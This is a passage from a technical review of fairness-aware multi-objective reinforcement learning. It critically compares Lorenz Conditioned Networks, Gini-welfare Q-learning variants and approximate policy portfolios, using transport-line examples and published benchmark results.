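PCN, the return-conditioned network from the previous section, uses part of its training to learn policies like line G, which gives two of the three groups only 1 per cent each. A city that has already ruled out such lines gains nothing from learning them, and with many groups the unwanted policies can fill most of the agent's memory. Michailidis and colleagues therefore change which runs the agent stores, while Siddique and colleagues change how it compares actions. Both restrictions apply during training, so they also limit what the city can choose later.

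### Filtering the agent's memory

*Lorenz Conditioned Networks* (LCN), the algorithm of Michailidis and colleagues, uses the same kind of network as PCN and also trains it to imitate stored runs. PCN favours runs whose returns lie close to the Pareto front of all stored returns. LCN instead uses the Lorenz set of these returns, both to set new targets for the agent and to decide which runs to delete.

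Each stored run gets a score, and when the memory is full, LCN deletes the runs with the highest scores first. The score depends on the distance d between the run's return and the nearest return in the Lorenz set:

score = d, if the crowding distance is above a threshold

score = 2(d + c), otherwise

LCN rescales each group's values to between 0 and 1 before measuring d. As in PCN, the constant c and the factor of 2 penalise near-duplicates, which have a small crowding distance. The right threshold depends on the number of groups. In a simulation with random returns, the share of penalised runs peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 for two groups and about 0.2 for five.

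### Aiming at a single point

Michailidis and colleagues try to fix two weaknesses of plain LCN. The returns in the Lorenz set keep changing as the agent improves, which makes training unstable, and some of them are very unequal. For example, from the earlier pair of (8, 0) and (3, 4), LCN would keep (8, 0) as a model for other runs. Two variants instead measure the distance from every run to one *reference point*.

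LCN-Redist takes the stored return with the highest total, T, and divides this total equally among the n groups:

t = (T/n, T/n, …, T/n)

LCN-Mean averages the m returns l₁, …, lₘ that pass the Lorenz test:

t = (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₘ) / m

Line A has the highest total of the eight lines (18), so the redistributed point is (6, 6, 6). The mean of A, B, C and D is (6.25, 6, 4.25). The next table shows each line's distance d under the four methods. The distances use unscaled percentages and ignore crowding.

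| Line | PCN | LCN | LCN-Redist | LCN-Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| E | 0 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| F | 0 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| G | 0 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| H | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

If the memory had room for only four lines, plain LCN would keep A, B, C and D, which form the Lorenz set. Both variants would keep H instead of A, although A has the highest total and C is better than H for every group. A single reference point can therefore favour a poor but balanced line over a good but less balanced one. With rescaled values, H still ranks ahead of at least one line in the Lorenz set.

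The mean also works poorly when few returns pass the test. If only (8, 0) and (3, 4) pass, their mean is (5.5, 2), which is equally far from both. The redistributed point, (4, 4), is much closer to (3, 4), so the less equal return, (8, 0), is removed first. But an earlier workshop paper by Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, *Lorenz Conditioned Networks for Fair Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the redistributed point can be unrealistic and can disadvantage policies that are not perfectly equal but still good enough.

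### Setting λ before training

LCN can also filter its memory by λ-Lorenz dominance, which becomes less strict as λ rises. When Michailidis and colleagues raised λ, the learned set's hypervolume grew, but its score for combining a high total with equality fell. They also compared two lines that start in the same cell, one produced by training with λ = 0 and the other with λ = 1. The lines run in a similar direction, but their stations and the areas they cross differ substantially.

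Michailidis and colleagues present λ as a way for decision-makers to control how strict the fairness requirement is. But λ determines which runs the agent keeps during training, so a council has to set it before seeing any lines. A planner can partly avoid this by training with a high λ, which is looser, and applying a stricter test to the learned policies afterwards. This works because the sets for different values of λ are nested, but it gives up much of the saving that the Lorenz filter offers. Training with λ = 0 and loosening the test afterwards does not work, because the agent tends to delete the runs that a looser setting would need.

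### A check on a small problem

Michailidis and colleagues first tested LCN on Deep Sea Treasure, where the submarine must balance treasure against the number of moves. LCN reached a hypervolume of 22,838, compared with 22,845 for PCN and 22,623 for GPI-LS, the method that trains for one weighted sum after another. They conclude that LCN performs about as well as PCN.

LCN's slightly lower score is what the Lorenz filter should produce. With the benchmark's standard treasure values, only six of the ten policies on the front pass the filter. These six have a hypervolume of exactly 22,838, measured from a reference point of 0 treasure and 200 moves, while the full front has 22,855. LCN's score did not vary between runs, so it probably found the Lorenz set every time. This is good evidence that the filter works on a small problem, but treasure and moves have no common unit, so balancing them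 has little to do with fairness.

### The experiments in Xi'an and Amsterdam

The main experiments use the transport environment from the first section. For Xi'an, Michailidis and colleagues took travel demand from one month of GPS data covering 25 million mobile phones. They had no such data for Amsterdam, so they estimated demand from population density, distance and how often people visit places.

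They varied the number of groups from two to ten and trained each method five times with different random seeds. Each run lasted at most 30,000 steps, enough to draw 1,500 lines of 20 moves in Xi'an or 3,000 lines of 10 moves in Amsterdam. They ran GPI-LS with at most six groups because its running time increased rapidly with the number of groups.

Besides hypervolume, they used two other measures. *Expected utility* takes many sets of priority weights, finds the highest weighted sum that any policy in the set achieves for each, and averages the results. *Sen welfare*, named after the economist Amartya Sen, scores a single policy:

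Sen welfare = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) × (1 − G)

Here G is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all groups get the same and approaches 1 when one of many groups gets everything. With the usual formula for G, line C scores 15, B scores 14, D scores 13.7 and A scores 12.7.

The following tables give the results for Xi'an. The scores are normalised, so they are best compared within a column, and higher is better.

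Hypervolume by number of groups:

| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPI-LS | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – | – | – |
| PCN | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| LCN | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| LCN-Redist | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
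| LCN-Mean | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Expected utility by number of groups:

| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPI-LS | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 | – | – | – | – |
| PCN | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| LCN | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
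| LCN-Redist | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| LCN-Mean | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Sen welfare by number of groups:

| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPI-LS | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.20 | – | – | – | – |
| PCN | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
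| LCN | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| LCN-Redist | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LCN-Mean | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

PCN has a larger hypervolume than LCN with up to four groups, but a smaller one with five or more. LCN's lead is the most surprising result, because PCN is designed to learn the whole Pareto front and LCN only part of it. Michailidis and colleagues attribute this lead to the size of the front, which grows so quickly with the number of groups that it becomes hard for a network to learn from examples. PCN returned fewer than ten policies for up to three groups but more than sixty for ten groups. LCN and LCN-Mean returned fewer than ten policies throughout, while LCN-Redist's sets stayed small for up to six groups and then grew towards the size of PCN's.

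The small memory may also have limited PCN's performance. Michailidis and colleagues tuned its size between 50 and 100 stored runs and did not test whether PCN improves with a larger one. With ten groups, PCN had more than sixty undominated returns, which would fill most of a memory that size and leave the filter little to remove.

The results for expected utility are less clear. Michailidis and colleagues write that LCN outperforms PCN with more than six groups, but in their results for seven groups, PCN scores 0.57 and LCN 0.50. LCN-Redist does much better than the others with nine and ten groups, perhaps because a reference point with equal values favours runs that serve every group. Expected utility is also calculated only from weighted sums, so finding lines such as B and C does not raise it.

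### Weaker results in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, the hypervolume of every method is 0.00 with five or more groups. A set has no hypervolume if each of its policies leaves some group at the reference level, and a line with only ten moves may be too short to serve many groups. For expected utility and Sen welfare, the results are:

| Method | 2 groups | 4 groups | 6 groups | 8 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
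| GPI-LS | 0.30 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.47 | – | – | – |
| PCN | 0.99 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.49 | 0.59 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.22 |
| LCN | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.21 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.62 |
| LCN-Redist | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.86 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.34 | 0.92 / 0.38 |
| LCN-Mean | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.21 / 0.90 | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.12 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.82 |

The first number in each cell is expected utility and the second is Sen welfare. PCN has a higher expected utility than plain LCN for up to seven groups, and GPI-LS has a higher expected utility than both with four groups. LCN-Redist has the highest expected utility with six or more groups, but its Sen welfare is below PCN's with four to seven groups. Plain LCN has higher Sen welfare than PCN for every number of groups in both cities.

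Even LCN's policies are far from equal in Amsterdam, where their Gini coefficient with ten groups is 0.57, compared with 0.74 for PCN. A Lorenz filter selects the most balanced policies the agent has found, but a short line can't serve ten neighbourhoods equally.

Michailidis and colleagues recommend LCN-Redist to decision-makers who want many different options. For strict fairness, they recommend plain LCN with few groups and LCN-Mean with many. Their results only partly support the advice on strict fairness, since in Amsterdam, with six and eight groups, LCN-Mean has lower Sen welfare than plain LCN.

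### Do the tests favour LCN?

For three groups, Sen welfare equals three times the generalised Gini welfare function (GGF) with weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. The policy with the highest Sen welfare therefore always belongs to the Lorenz set, the set of policies that LCN searches for. Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge that they designed LCN to do well on Sen welfare.

Their formula covers only one policy, so it also matters how they combine the scores of several. If they averaged the scores, PCN would score lower for offering extra options. The seven lines on the example's Pareto front have an average Sen welfare of 12.1, while the four lines in the Lorenz set average 13.8. Yet both sets contain line C, which has the highest Sen welfare, so a council that wants to maximize Sen welfare would do equally well with either. Comparing the best policy in each set would avoid this problem.

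Michailidis and colleagues stopped training GPI-LS at 30,000 steps so that all methods had the same budget, whereas its original experiments on larger problems ran for over 200,000. Their comparison therefore shows which method does best with little training, but is inconclusive about which would eventually learn the best set of policies.

The environment may also put GPI-LS at a disadvantage. As described in the article, the state is only the current cell, but the reward for a move depends on which cells the line already connects. Two lines can therefore reach the same cell with different future rewards, and GPI-LS can't distinguish them. PCN and LCN also receive the return still to be collected, which reflects part of the line's history.

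All the test problems are deterministic. Michailidis and colleagues state that LCN can also be used in random environments, but it learns from the returns of single runs, so, like PCN, it tends to treat a lucky run as evidence of a good policy. The reported results also changed between the workshop paper and the journal article. With ten groups in Xi'an, LCN's Gini coefficient was 0.19 in the first and 0.30 in the second, although both give a margin of error of at most 0.01. LCN beat PCN on this measure in both papers, but the size of its lead appears to depend on details of the set-up.

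### Building the Gini function into Q-learning

Siddique and colleagues start from Envelope Q-learning, which trains one network for all weights, and replace the weighted sum with the GGF. A user can then enter any decreasing weights, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The researchers propose three algorithms, each extending the previous one.

The simplest is F-MDQ. After an action earns the reward vector r and leads to state s′, it moves the network's output towards

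r + γQ(s′, a\*, w)

where a\* is the action a′ with the highest GGF score for r + γQ(s′, a′, w). The rest of the training follows Envelope Q-learning.

F-MDQ considers the latest reward but not earlier ones. Siddique and colleagues show why this matters with an agent that has already collected (10, 0) for two groups. It can now earn either (0, 10) or (5, 5), and the GGF weights are (0.8, 0.2).

| Next reward | GGF of the next reward | Total for the run | GGF of the total |
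|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

Although (5, 5) looks fairer on its own, (0, 10) makes up for the earlier imbalance. FN-MDQ therefore adds the accrued reward (the discounted sum of all rewards collected so far in the run) to the state, so that the agent can favour groups that have received little.

FNS-MDQ also lets the agent choose its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on their Q-values. As with lotteries over whole policies, this can produce average returns that no deterministic policy achieves. All three algorithms require a finite set of actions.

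### Is the update valid for a fairness criterion?

Q-learning assumes that the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. This holds for weighted sums, because earlier rewards add the same amount to the score of every option. It fails for the GGF. In the example, the best next reward is (0, 10) after (10, 0) but (5, 5) after (0, 0). *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains more generally that returns are no longer additive under a non-linear formula, which is incompatible with the Bellman equation that Q-learning's update is based on.

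Adding accrued rewards to the state can solve this, but only if the algorithm uses them correctly. *AETDICE* (2026) also changes the reward, so that each action's reward is the amount by which it raises the score of the run so far. In the example, the accrued (10, 0) has a GGF score of 2. Earning (0, 10) raises the score to 10, for a reward of 8, while earning (5, 5) raises it to 7, for a reward of 5. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the final score, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it.

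FN-MDQ keeps the original reward vectors. According to its printed formula, it selects the action with the highest GGF score for Q(s′, a′, w), which covers only future rewards. In the example, it would score (0, 10) at 2 and (5, 5) at 5, and so choose (5, 5), which Siddique and colleagues call less fair. To choose (0, 10), it would have to add the accrued reward to the future rewards before applying the GGF. Their program may include this step even though the printed formula omits it.

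The printed formula for FNS-MDQ has a similar problem. It multiplies each action's Q-vector by the probability of that action, applies the GGF and adds up the results. This gives the average of the actions' scores, not the score of their average return, so it leaves out the benefit of randomising. Suppose two actions lead to (10, 0) and (0, 10). With weights of (0.8, 0.2), each scores 2, so the formula gives 2 for every mixture. But choosing each action half the time gives an average return of (5, 5), which scores 5.

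Correcting FN-MDQ would not be enough in random environments, because Siddique and colleagues aim to maximise the welfare of average returns, not of each run. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent receives (10, 0) or may choose between (0, 10) and (5, 5). Choosing (0, 10) gives an average of (5, 5), which scores 5, while choosing (5, 5) gives an average of (7.5, 2.5), which scores 3.5. The agent's accrued reward is (0, 0) when it chooses, so the state doesn't show that group 1 receives 10 in the other half of the runs.

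Siddique and colleagues prove that some policy that depends on past rewards scores at least as high as every policy that ignores them, and they prove a similar result for randomised policies. Neither result shows that their updates find such a policy, and they give no equivalent of the convergence proof for Envelope Q-learning. Fan and colleagues, who earlier combined history-dependent choices with a non-linear update, describe the problem as challenging even when a table can hold every value.

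Using accrued rewards also has a practical drawback. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that such a policy needs the reward signal, or a substitute for it, after learning has ended. An agent that allocates hospital beds, for example, would need up-to-date figures on how much each group of patients has benefited. LCN has the same requirement because it subtracts each reward from its target. The requirement is easy to meet for a planned transport line, where a computer can calculate every reward in advance.

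### Results in three simulations

Siddique and colleagues tested their algorithms on the three problems from the comparison in the previous section. In species conservation, the agent manages sea otters and the abalones they eat, for instance by introducing otters or preventing poaching, and its rewards are the two species' population densities. In resource gathering, it collects gold, gems and stones on a grid of 25 cells. Gold and gems are worth 1 each, and stones are worth 0.4. In web advertising, it chooses which of seven products to advertise, or shows a general advertisement, and earns a reward when a customer buys the advertised product.

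The table shows the average hypervolume over five runs and its variation, with the number of non-dominated policies in brackets. As before, units differ between columns.

| Method | Species conservation | Resource gathering | Web advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 (5.6) | 17.51 ± 3.73 (19.8) | 10.55 ± 1.96 (51.5) |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 ± 0.19 (6.6) | 16.92 ± 1.63 (31.3) | 10.45 ± 2.40 (48.0) |
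| FN-MDQ | 2.34 ± 0.07 (11.7) | 20.38 ± 1.49 (33.5) | 10.51 ± 2.42 (52.2) |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 ± 0.20 (15.4) | 24.40 ± 2.22 (36.1) | 10.62 ± 2.45 (51.1) |

Replacing the weighted sum with the GGF slightly reduced the average hypervolume in all three problems. FNS-MDQ had the highest average in each, but only its lead in resource gathering is clear. In species conservation, GPI-LS reached 2.82, which is within the variation of FNS-MDQ's result. In web advertising, all the differences are small compared with the variation.

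Accrued rewards do not easily explain why FN-MDQ improves on F-MDQ in resource gathering. The state in that problem already includes how many of each resource the agent has collected, so F-MDQ has nearly the same information as FN-MDQ.

Siddique and colleagues also report that their algorithms had the highest GGF scores in all three problems. These algorithms usually had the smallest relative differences between objectives, although FNS-MDQ was less even in resource gathering because it collected more of the most plentiful resource. The higher GGF scores are unsurprising, since the other methods were not trained for the GGF. The researchers calculated these measures across all of each method's non-dominated policies, so a set with extra, less equal policies may again look less fair than it is. A better test would compare the best GGF score in each set.

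They then tested weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) in species conservation and found that Envelope Q-learning gave unbalanced populations, while their own algorithms gave more balanced ones. But the weights mean different things in the two kinds of method. In Envelope Q-learning, (0.1, 0.9) gives one named species nine times the weight of the other, so an unbalanced result may be what the user requested. The GGF requires decreasing weights, so (0.1, 0.9) has to become (0.9, 0.1), and the three settings test only two different criteria.

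The comparison with PCN is also open to doubt because the published settings for web advertising list a target return with five entries, although the problem has seven products. This may be a misprint, but if PCN ran with these settings, its weak result in that problem is little evidence against the algorithm.

### What the city can still choose

Siddique and colleagues did not compare their algorithms with LCN, so there is no direct evidence on which finds fairer policies. The methods do leave different choices open, which the table below shows for the eight lines, assuming each method learns perfectly.

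| Method | Fixed before training | Chosen afterwards | Available lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCN | Lorenz dominance | a target return | A, B, C, D |
| LCN with λ | the value of λ | a target return | A to D at λ = 0, A to G at λ = 1 |
| F-MDQ | the GGF | the Gini weights | A, C, D |
| FNS-MDQ | the GGF and the use of chance | the Gini weights | mixtures, such as A and D |

A target return is easier to discuss in a council meeting than a set of Gini weights, because it specifies what each group would get. The council should pick the target from the list of returns that LCN has achieved, because the network may not achieve others. Siddique and colleagues object that training on specific targets makes it harder to serve new preferences. Their network accepts any Gini weights, but the planner has to try the resulting policy before the council can learn what each group would get.

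If the planner tried many weights and listed the results, the council would see little difference between the two methods, though the list would still lack line B, which no Gini weights select. Neither method includes line E at its strictest setting, so a council that may want to put group 3 first should train LCN with λ above 0 or use a method without a fairness filter.

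## Can a few policies cover a whole family of fairness criteria?

A council can shorten its list of policies further if it accepts a policy that is nearly the best by its criterion. Line C, for example, gives every group 5 per cent, so its p-mean is 5 for every p. The highest p-mean of any line is 6, which A reaches at p = 1. A council that builds C therefore gets at least 83 per cent of the best possible score, whichever p it later adopts.

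Kim and colleagues turn this idea into a method. Their *α-approximate portfolio* is a set of policies that contains, for every p up to 1, at least one policy whose p-mean is at least α times the best possible. Line C alone is such a portfolio when α = 0.8, but the council needs two lines when α = 0.9.

The share α is easy to interpret because cutting every group's value by a tenth also cuts the p-mean by a tenth. Under the council's criterion, a policy with 90 per cent of the best score is as good as the best policy with every group's benefit cut by a tenth. However, the percentage depends on the formula, even when two formulas rank policies in the same order. For example, Line C reaches 95 per cent of D's geometric mean but only 87 per cent of D's Nash product.

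### How one policy covers a range of p

The algorithm works upwards from a strongly negative p to p = 1. For N groups, it starts at

p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α)

For α = 0.9, p₀ is about −10.4 with three groups and −23.6 with twelve. Values of p below p₀ need no search, because at p₀ or below a policy's p-mean is close to what its worst-off group gets, at most 1/α times as much. The best policy for p₀ therefore achieves at least α times the best possible p-mean for every lower p, including max-min.

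Above p₀, the algorithm relies on monotonicity. A policy's p-mean never falls as p rises. Line B's, for instance, is 4 at minus infinity, 5.06 at −1 and 5.33 at 1. The best possible score never falls either. Suppose a policy's score at p = a is at least α times the best possible score at some higher value b. Then for every q between a and b:

policy's score at q ≥ policy's score at a ≥ α × best score at b ≥ α × best score at q

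One comparison between the two ends thus settles the whole interval. To find a suitable b, the algorithm uses a line search:

1. Find the best policy for the current p and add it to the portfolio. Set a to the current p and b to 1.
2. If the policy's score at a is at least α times the best score at b, the policy covers everything up to b. Stop if b is 1, and otherwise return to step 1 with p = b.
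3. If not, find the best score at the midpoint of a and b. If the policy's score at a is at least √α times that score, move a up to the midpoint. Otherwise move b down to it. Return to step 2.

Each new value of p requires a *solve*, which means finding the best policy for that p. For the eight lines and α = 0.9, the algorithm needs seven:

| p | Best line | Best score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
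| −10.4 | C | 5 | C joins the portfolio |
| 1 | A | 6 | C's score of 5 is below 0.9 × 6, so the search starts |
| −4.7 | C | 5 | a moves up |
| −1.9 | C | 5 | a moves up |
| −0.43 | B | 5.13 | a moves up |
| 0.29 | D | 5.37 | b moves down, C covers everything up to here and D joins |
| 0.64 | A | 5.64 | a moves up and D covers the rest |

The portfolio consists of C and D. It does worst at p = 1, where D's total of 17 is 94 per cent of A's 18. The algorithm also found A and B but left them out because C and D are enough for the guarantee. A planner who keeps every policy the search finds would have the whole Lorenz set without further search.

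They are worth keeping because the guarantee limits the loss in the score but not the loss to any one group. A council that wants the highest total and has only C and D would choose D, which lowers the total by one point but group 1's share by seven.

### How many policies and solves it takes

Kim and colleagues assume that every reward lies between a lowest value L and a highest value U, both above zero. The ratio κ = U/L determines how long the portfolio can become. According to their proof, the algorithm returns at most

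1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/α)

policies. The √α in the line search is the reason. Except in the last search, each new p has a best score at least 1/√α times that of the previous one, and the best score can rise by a factor of at most κ in total.

This limit can be very loose. The values of the eight lines run from 1 to 12, so κ is 12 and the limit at α = 0.9 is 48 policies. But the argument depends only on the ratio of the best possible average to the best possible minimum. For the eight lines this ratio is 6/5, which lowers the limit to four. A few policies are therefore enough when protecting the worst-off group reduces the total only slightly.

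The limit does not depend on the number of groups, N, whereas the guaranteed size of an ε-covering of the Pareto front grows exponentially with N. The number of solves depends only slightly on N. Kim and colleagues give a bound proportional to (ln κ)² ln ln N / ln(1/α), ignoring lower-order terms. The ln ln N factor is 0.9 for 12 groups and 2.6 for a million. The version in their appendix also divides by ln ln(1/α), which is negative for every α above 0.37, so it can't be right as printed. An earlier step of the proof gives a usable bound of 15 halvings per line search for 12 groups, κ = 10 and α = 0.9.

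The p-means need so few policies because they vary with a single parameter, p. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025), in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, found the same for costs, such as the distances that different groups travel to a pharmacy. For any family of criteria that moves steadily from the total cost to the highest cost, a number of solutions proportional to (log N)/ε is enough to come within a factor of about 1 + ε of the best for each criterion. For weighted sums, which have a separate weight for each group, they show that the number of solutions must grow exponentially with N without further assumptions.

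Every p-mean treats the groups alike, so a council that wants to prioritize one group needs a portfolio for weighted sums. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) builds such portfolios for language models, where the objectives are qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. The method trains a model for new weights only if the existing models can't be shown to be good enough, but the guaranteed upper limit on portfolio size still grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

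### Working with a fixed budget

If each solve means training a policy, a planner may prefer to fix the number of solves in advance. Kim and colleagues propose a heuristic that solves for p₀ first and for p = 1 second. For each interval between the values tried so far, it takes the policy from the left end and calculates what share of the best score that policy reaches at the right end. It next solves for the midpoint of the interval with the lowest share, and it keeps every policy it finds.

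With the eight lines, the first two solves give C and A, which together reach about 95 per cent of the best score for every p. That is slightly better than the full algorithm does after seven solves. The third and fourth solves return C again, the fifth finds B, and the sixth finds D.

Kim and colleagues also suggest a *warm start*, in which training for a new p begins from the best policy for a nearby p. They prove that when p increases to q, this policy loses at most (q − p)UHκ ln κ in score, where H is the number of steps in a run. The bound supports a warm start only for tiny changes in p. If returns run from 1 to 12, the bound exceeds the highest possible score once p changes by more than about 0.03. They don't test the warm start in their experiments.

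### Three experiments

Kim and colleagues tested both algorithms on three problems:

- **Disaster relief.** An agency divides limited aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods that differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure. If a cluster gets less than it needs, its need may grow.
- **Health calls.** The Indian charity ARMMAN sends automated voice messages to mothers, and health workers can phone a limited number of them each week. The simulation covers 2,100 women over 12 weeks, with rewards that favour different social groups.
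- **Taxi.** A driver on a grid of 36 cells serves four routes but can carry only one passenger at a time.

For each portfolio, the table shows the lowest share of the best score it reached across all tested values of p, with the number of solves in brackets. The heuristic needs one solve per policy. The last column gives the average result of choosing the same number of p values at random.

| Problem | Policies | Full algorithm | Heuristic | Random p |
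|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | 1 | 0.706 (2) | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| | 2 | 0.904 (9) | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| | 3 | 0.937 (19) | 0.921 | 0.892 |
| | 4 | 0.998 (43) | 0.921 | 0.888 |
| | 5 | 1.000 (62) | 0.921 | 0.889 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 (2) | 0.938 | 0.716 |
| | 2 | 0.982 (7) | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| | 5 | 0.994 (30) | 0.982 | 0.957 |
| | 7 | 1.000 (69) | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| Taxi | 1 | 0.66 (17) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
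| | 2 | 0.61 (30) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| | 3 | 0.97 (44) | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| | 8 | 0.87 (118) | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| | 10 | 0.99 (144) | 0.92 | 0.65 |

A few policies were enough in every problem. Two or more random values of p also did fairly well in disaster relief and health calls, so choosing p carefully mattered most in the taxi problem. In disaster relief, the heuristic stopped improving after two policies. Its p₀ was −23.6, so its next midpoints may have been −11.3, −5.1 and −2.1, all low enough that they could easily give the same policy.

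The taxi results are noisy. The full algorithm's share falls to 0.87 with eight policies, although Kim and colleagues set α to 0.9. They attribute this to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding optimal policies. The heuristic's second portfolio is its first plus one more policy, so the true share can't fall, yet the reported share drops from 0.66 to 0.61. Differences of about 0.05 in this problem therefore mean little.

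The high shares in the other two problems are relative only to the candidate policies. Kim and colleagues chose from finite sets of ready-made policies in all three problems, with 10,000 candidates in disaster relief and 200 in health calls. The disaster policies follow simple priorities, such as serving the poorest clusters first, or mixtures of them. A share of 1.000 means that no candidate would have been better for any p tested, but a policy outside the set might be. Each solve also took little computation, because it only meant searching the list. If each solve took the 200 episodes of training that the taxi policies received, 144 solves would take 28,800 episodes.

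The theory also requires every reward to be positive. In the taxi problem, the driver earns 30 for a delivery, earns nothing for moving and loses 10 for trying to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place, so κ has no meaningful value and the bounds don't apply. A transport line that leaves one group with nothing causes a similar problem, because its p-mean is 0 for every p ≤ 0, however much the other groups gain.

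### One policy for every symmetric criterion

Line C reaches 83 per cent of the best score for a much wider class of criteria than the p-means. *Simultaneous Optimization via Approximate Majorization for Concave Profits or Convex Costs* (Goel and Meyerson, 2006) studies all criteria that treat the parties alike, never fall when someone gains, are concave (so that equal further gains add less and less) and are 0 when everyone gets nothing. The p-means and the generalised Gini welfare function (GGF) meet these conditions.

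Goel and Meyerson proved that a policy reaches a share α of the best score for all these criteria exactly when each entry of its Lorenz vector is at least α times the highest value that any policy achieves for that entry. Among the eight lines, the highest values for the three entries are 5, 10 and 18. The first two come from C and the third from A. C's Lorenz vector is (5, 10, 15), so C guarantees 15/18, or 83 per cent, of the best score on every criterion. B guarantees 80 per cent, D 60 per cent and A 40 per cent.

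Each Lorenz entry is one of these criteria, so a policy that does well on all the criteria must do well on each entry. Conversely, if every entry is at least α times the best, multiplying the policy's values by 1/α gives a vector that no policy Lorenz-dominates and that scores at least as high as every policy. Because the criterion is concave and equals 0 when all values are 0, this scaling raises the score by a factor of at most 1/α, so the original score was at least α times the best.

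The percentage guarantee requires the starting point of 0. Cho and Goel (2005) point out in *Pricing for Fairness* that the sum of logarithms does not meet this condition. That sum ranks policies in the same order as Nash welfare, but the guarantee holds only for the geometric mean.

If the city must commit to one policy, there may be no good one. Suppose two groups can get either (1, 1) or (0, 100). The first option has 2 per cent of the best total, and the second leaves one group with nothing. Choosing between them by coin toss gives averages of (0.5, 50.5), which is at least half of the best possible value for both Lorenz entries. Goel and Meyerson use the same averaging to show that, with lotteries and N groups, some policy always reaches a share of at least 1/N. They also prove an often better bound that depends only on the logarithm of the ratio between the best average and the best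 minimum.

For the eight lines, the earlier lottery, which picks A with probability 3/11 and D with probability 8/11, reaches at least 92 per cent of the best lottery's score for every criterion in the class. A planner with a known model can efficiently find the lottery with the highest such guarantee. Goel and Meyerson's method solves one linear program for each Lorenz entry and one more to balance them. The state-action frequencies provide the linear constraints it needs.

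Burdens are harder to share out than benefits. In an example adapted from Goel and Meyerson, 5,000 people live in each of two villages 1 kilometre apart, and one person lives 100 kilometres from both. A planner can open two clinics. If each village gets one, the total distance travelled is 100 kilometres, but the remote resident travels all of it. If one clinic goes to the remote resident and the other to a village, nobody travels more than 1 kilometre, but the total is 5,000 kilometres. Each choice is at least 50 times worse than the other on either the total distance or the longest distance anyone travels.

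More solutions can help in such cases. In *Balancing Notions of Equity*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023) studied how to divide identical jobs among d workers of different speeds. A single schedule can be worse than the best by a factor that grows with √d, but a portfolio whose size is proportional to log d reduces this factor to just over 4 for every criterion that gives the heaviest workloads the most weight. They also warn that, although a single schedule that does well on the total workload of the k busiest workers for every k does well on all these criteria, the same rule fails for portfolios. If different schedules do well for different k, there may be none that suits a criterion combining several values of k. A portfolio for the p-means therefore may not cover every GGF, although C and D happen to cover them all to within 94 per cent.

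### Training for several criteria at once

A council that already has a short list of criteria could train a policy for each and share experience between the training runs. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues do this in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, with one learner per criterion. At each step, every learner proposes an action, and the algorithm carries out one at random. All learners then store the resulting reward vector and next state and update their own policies.

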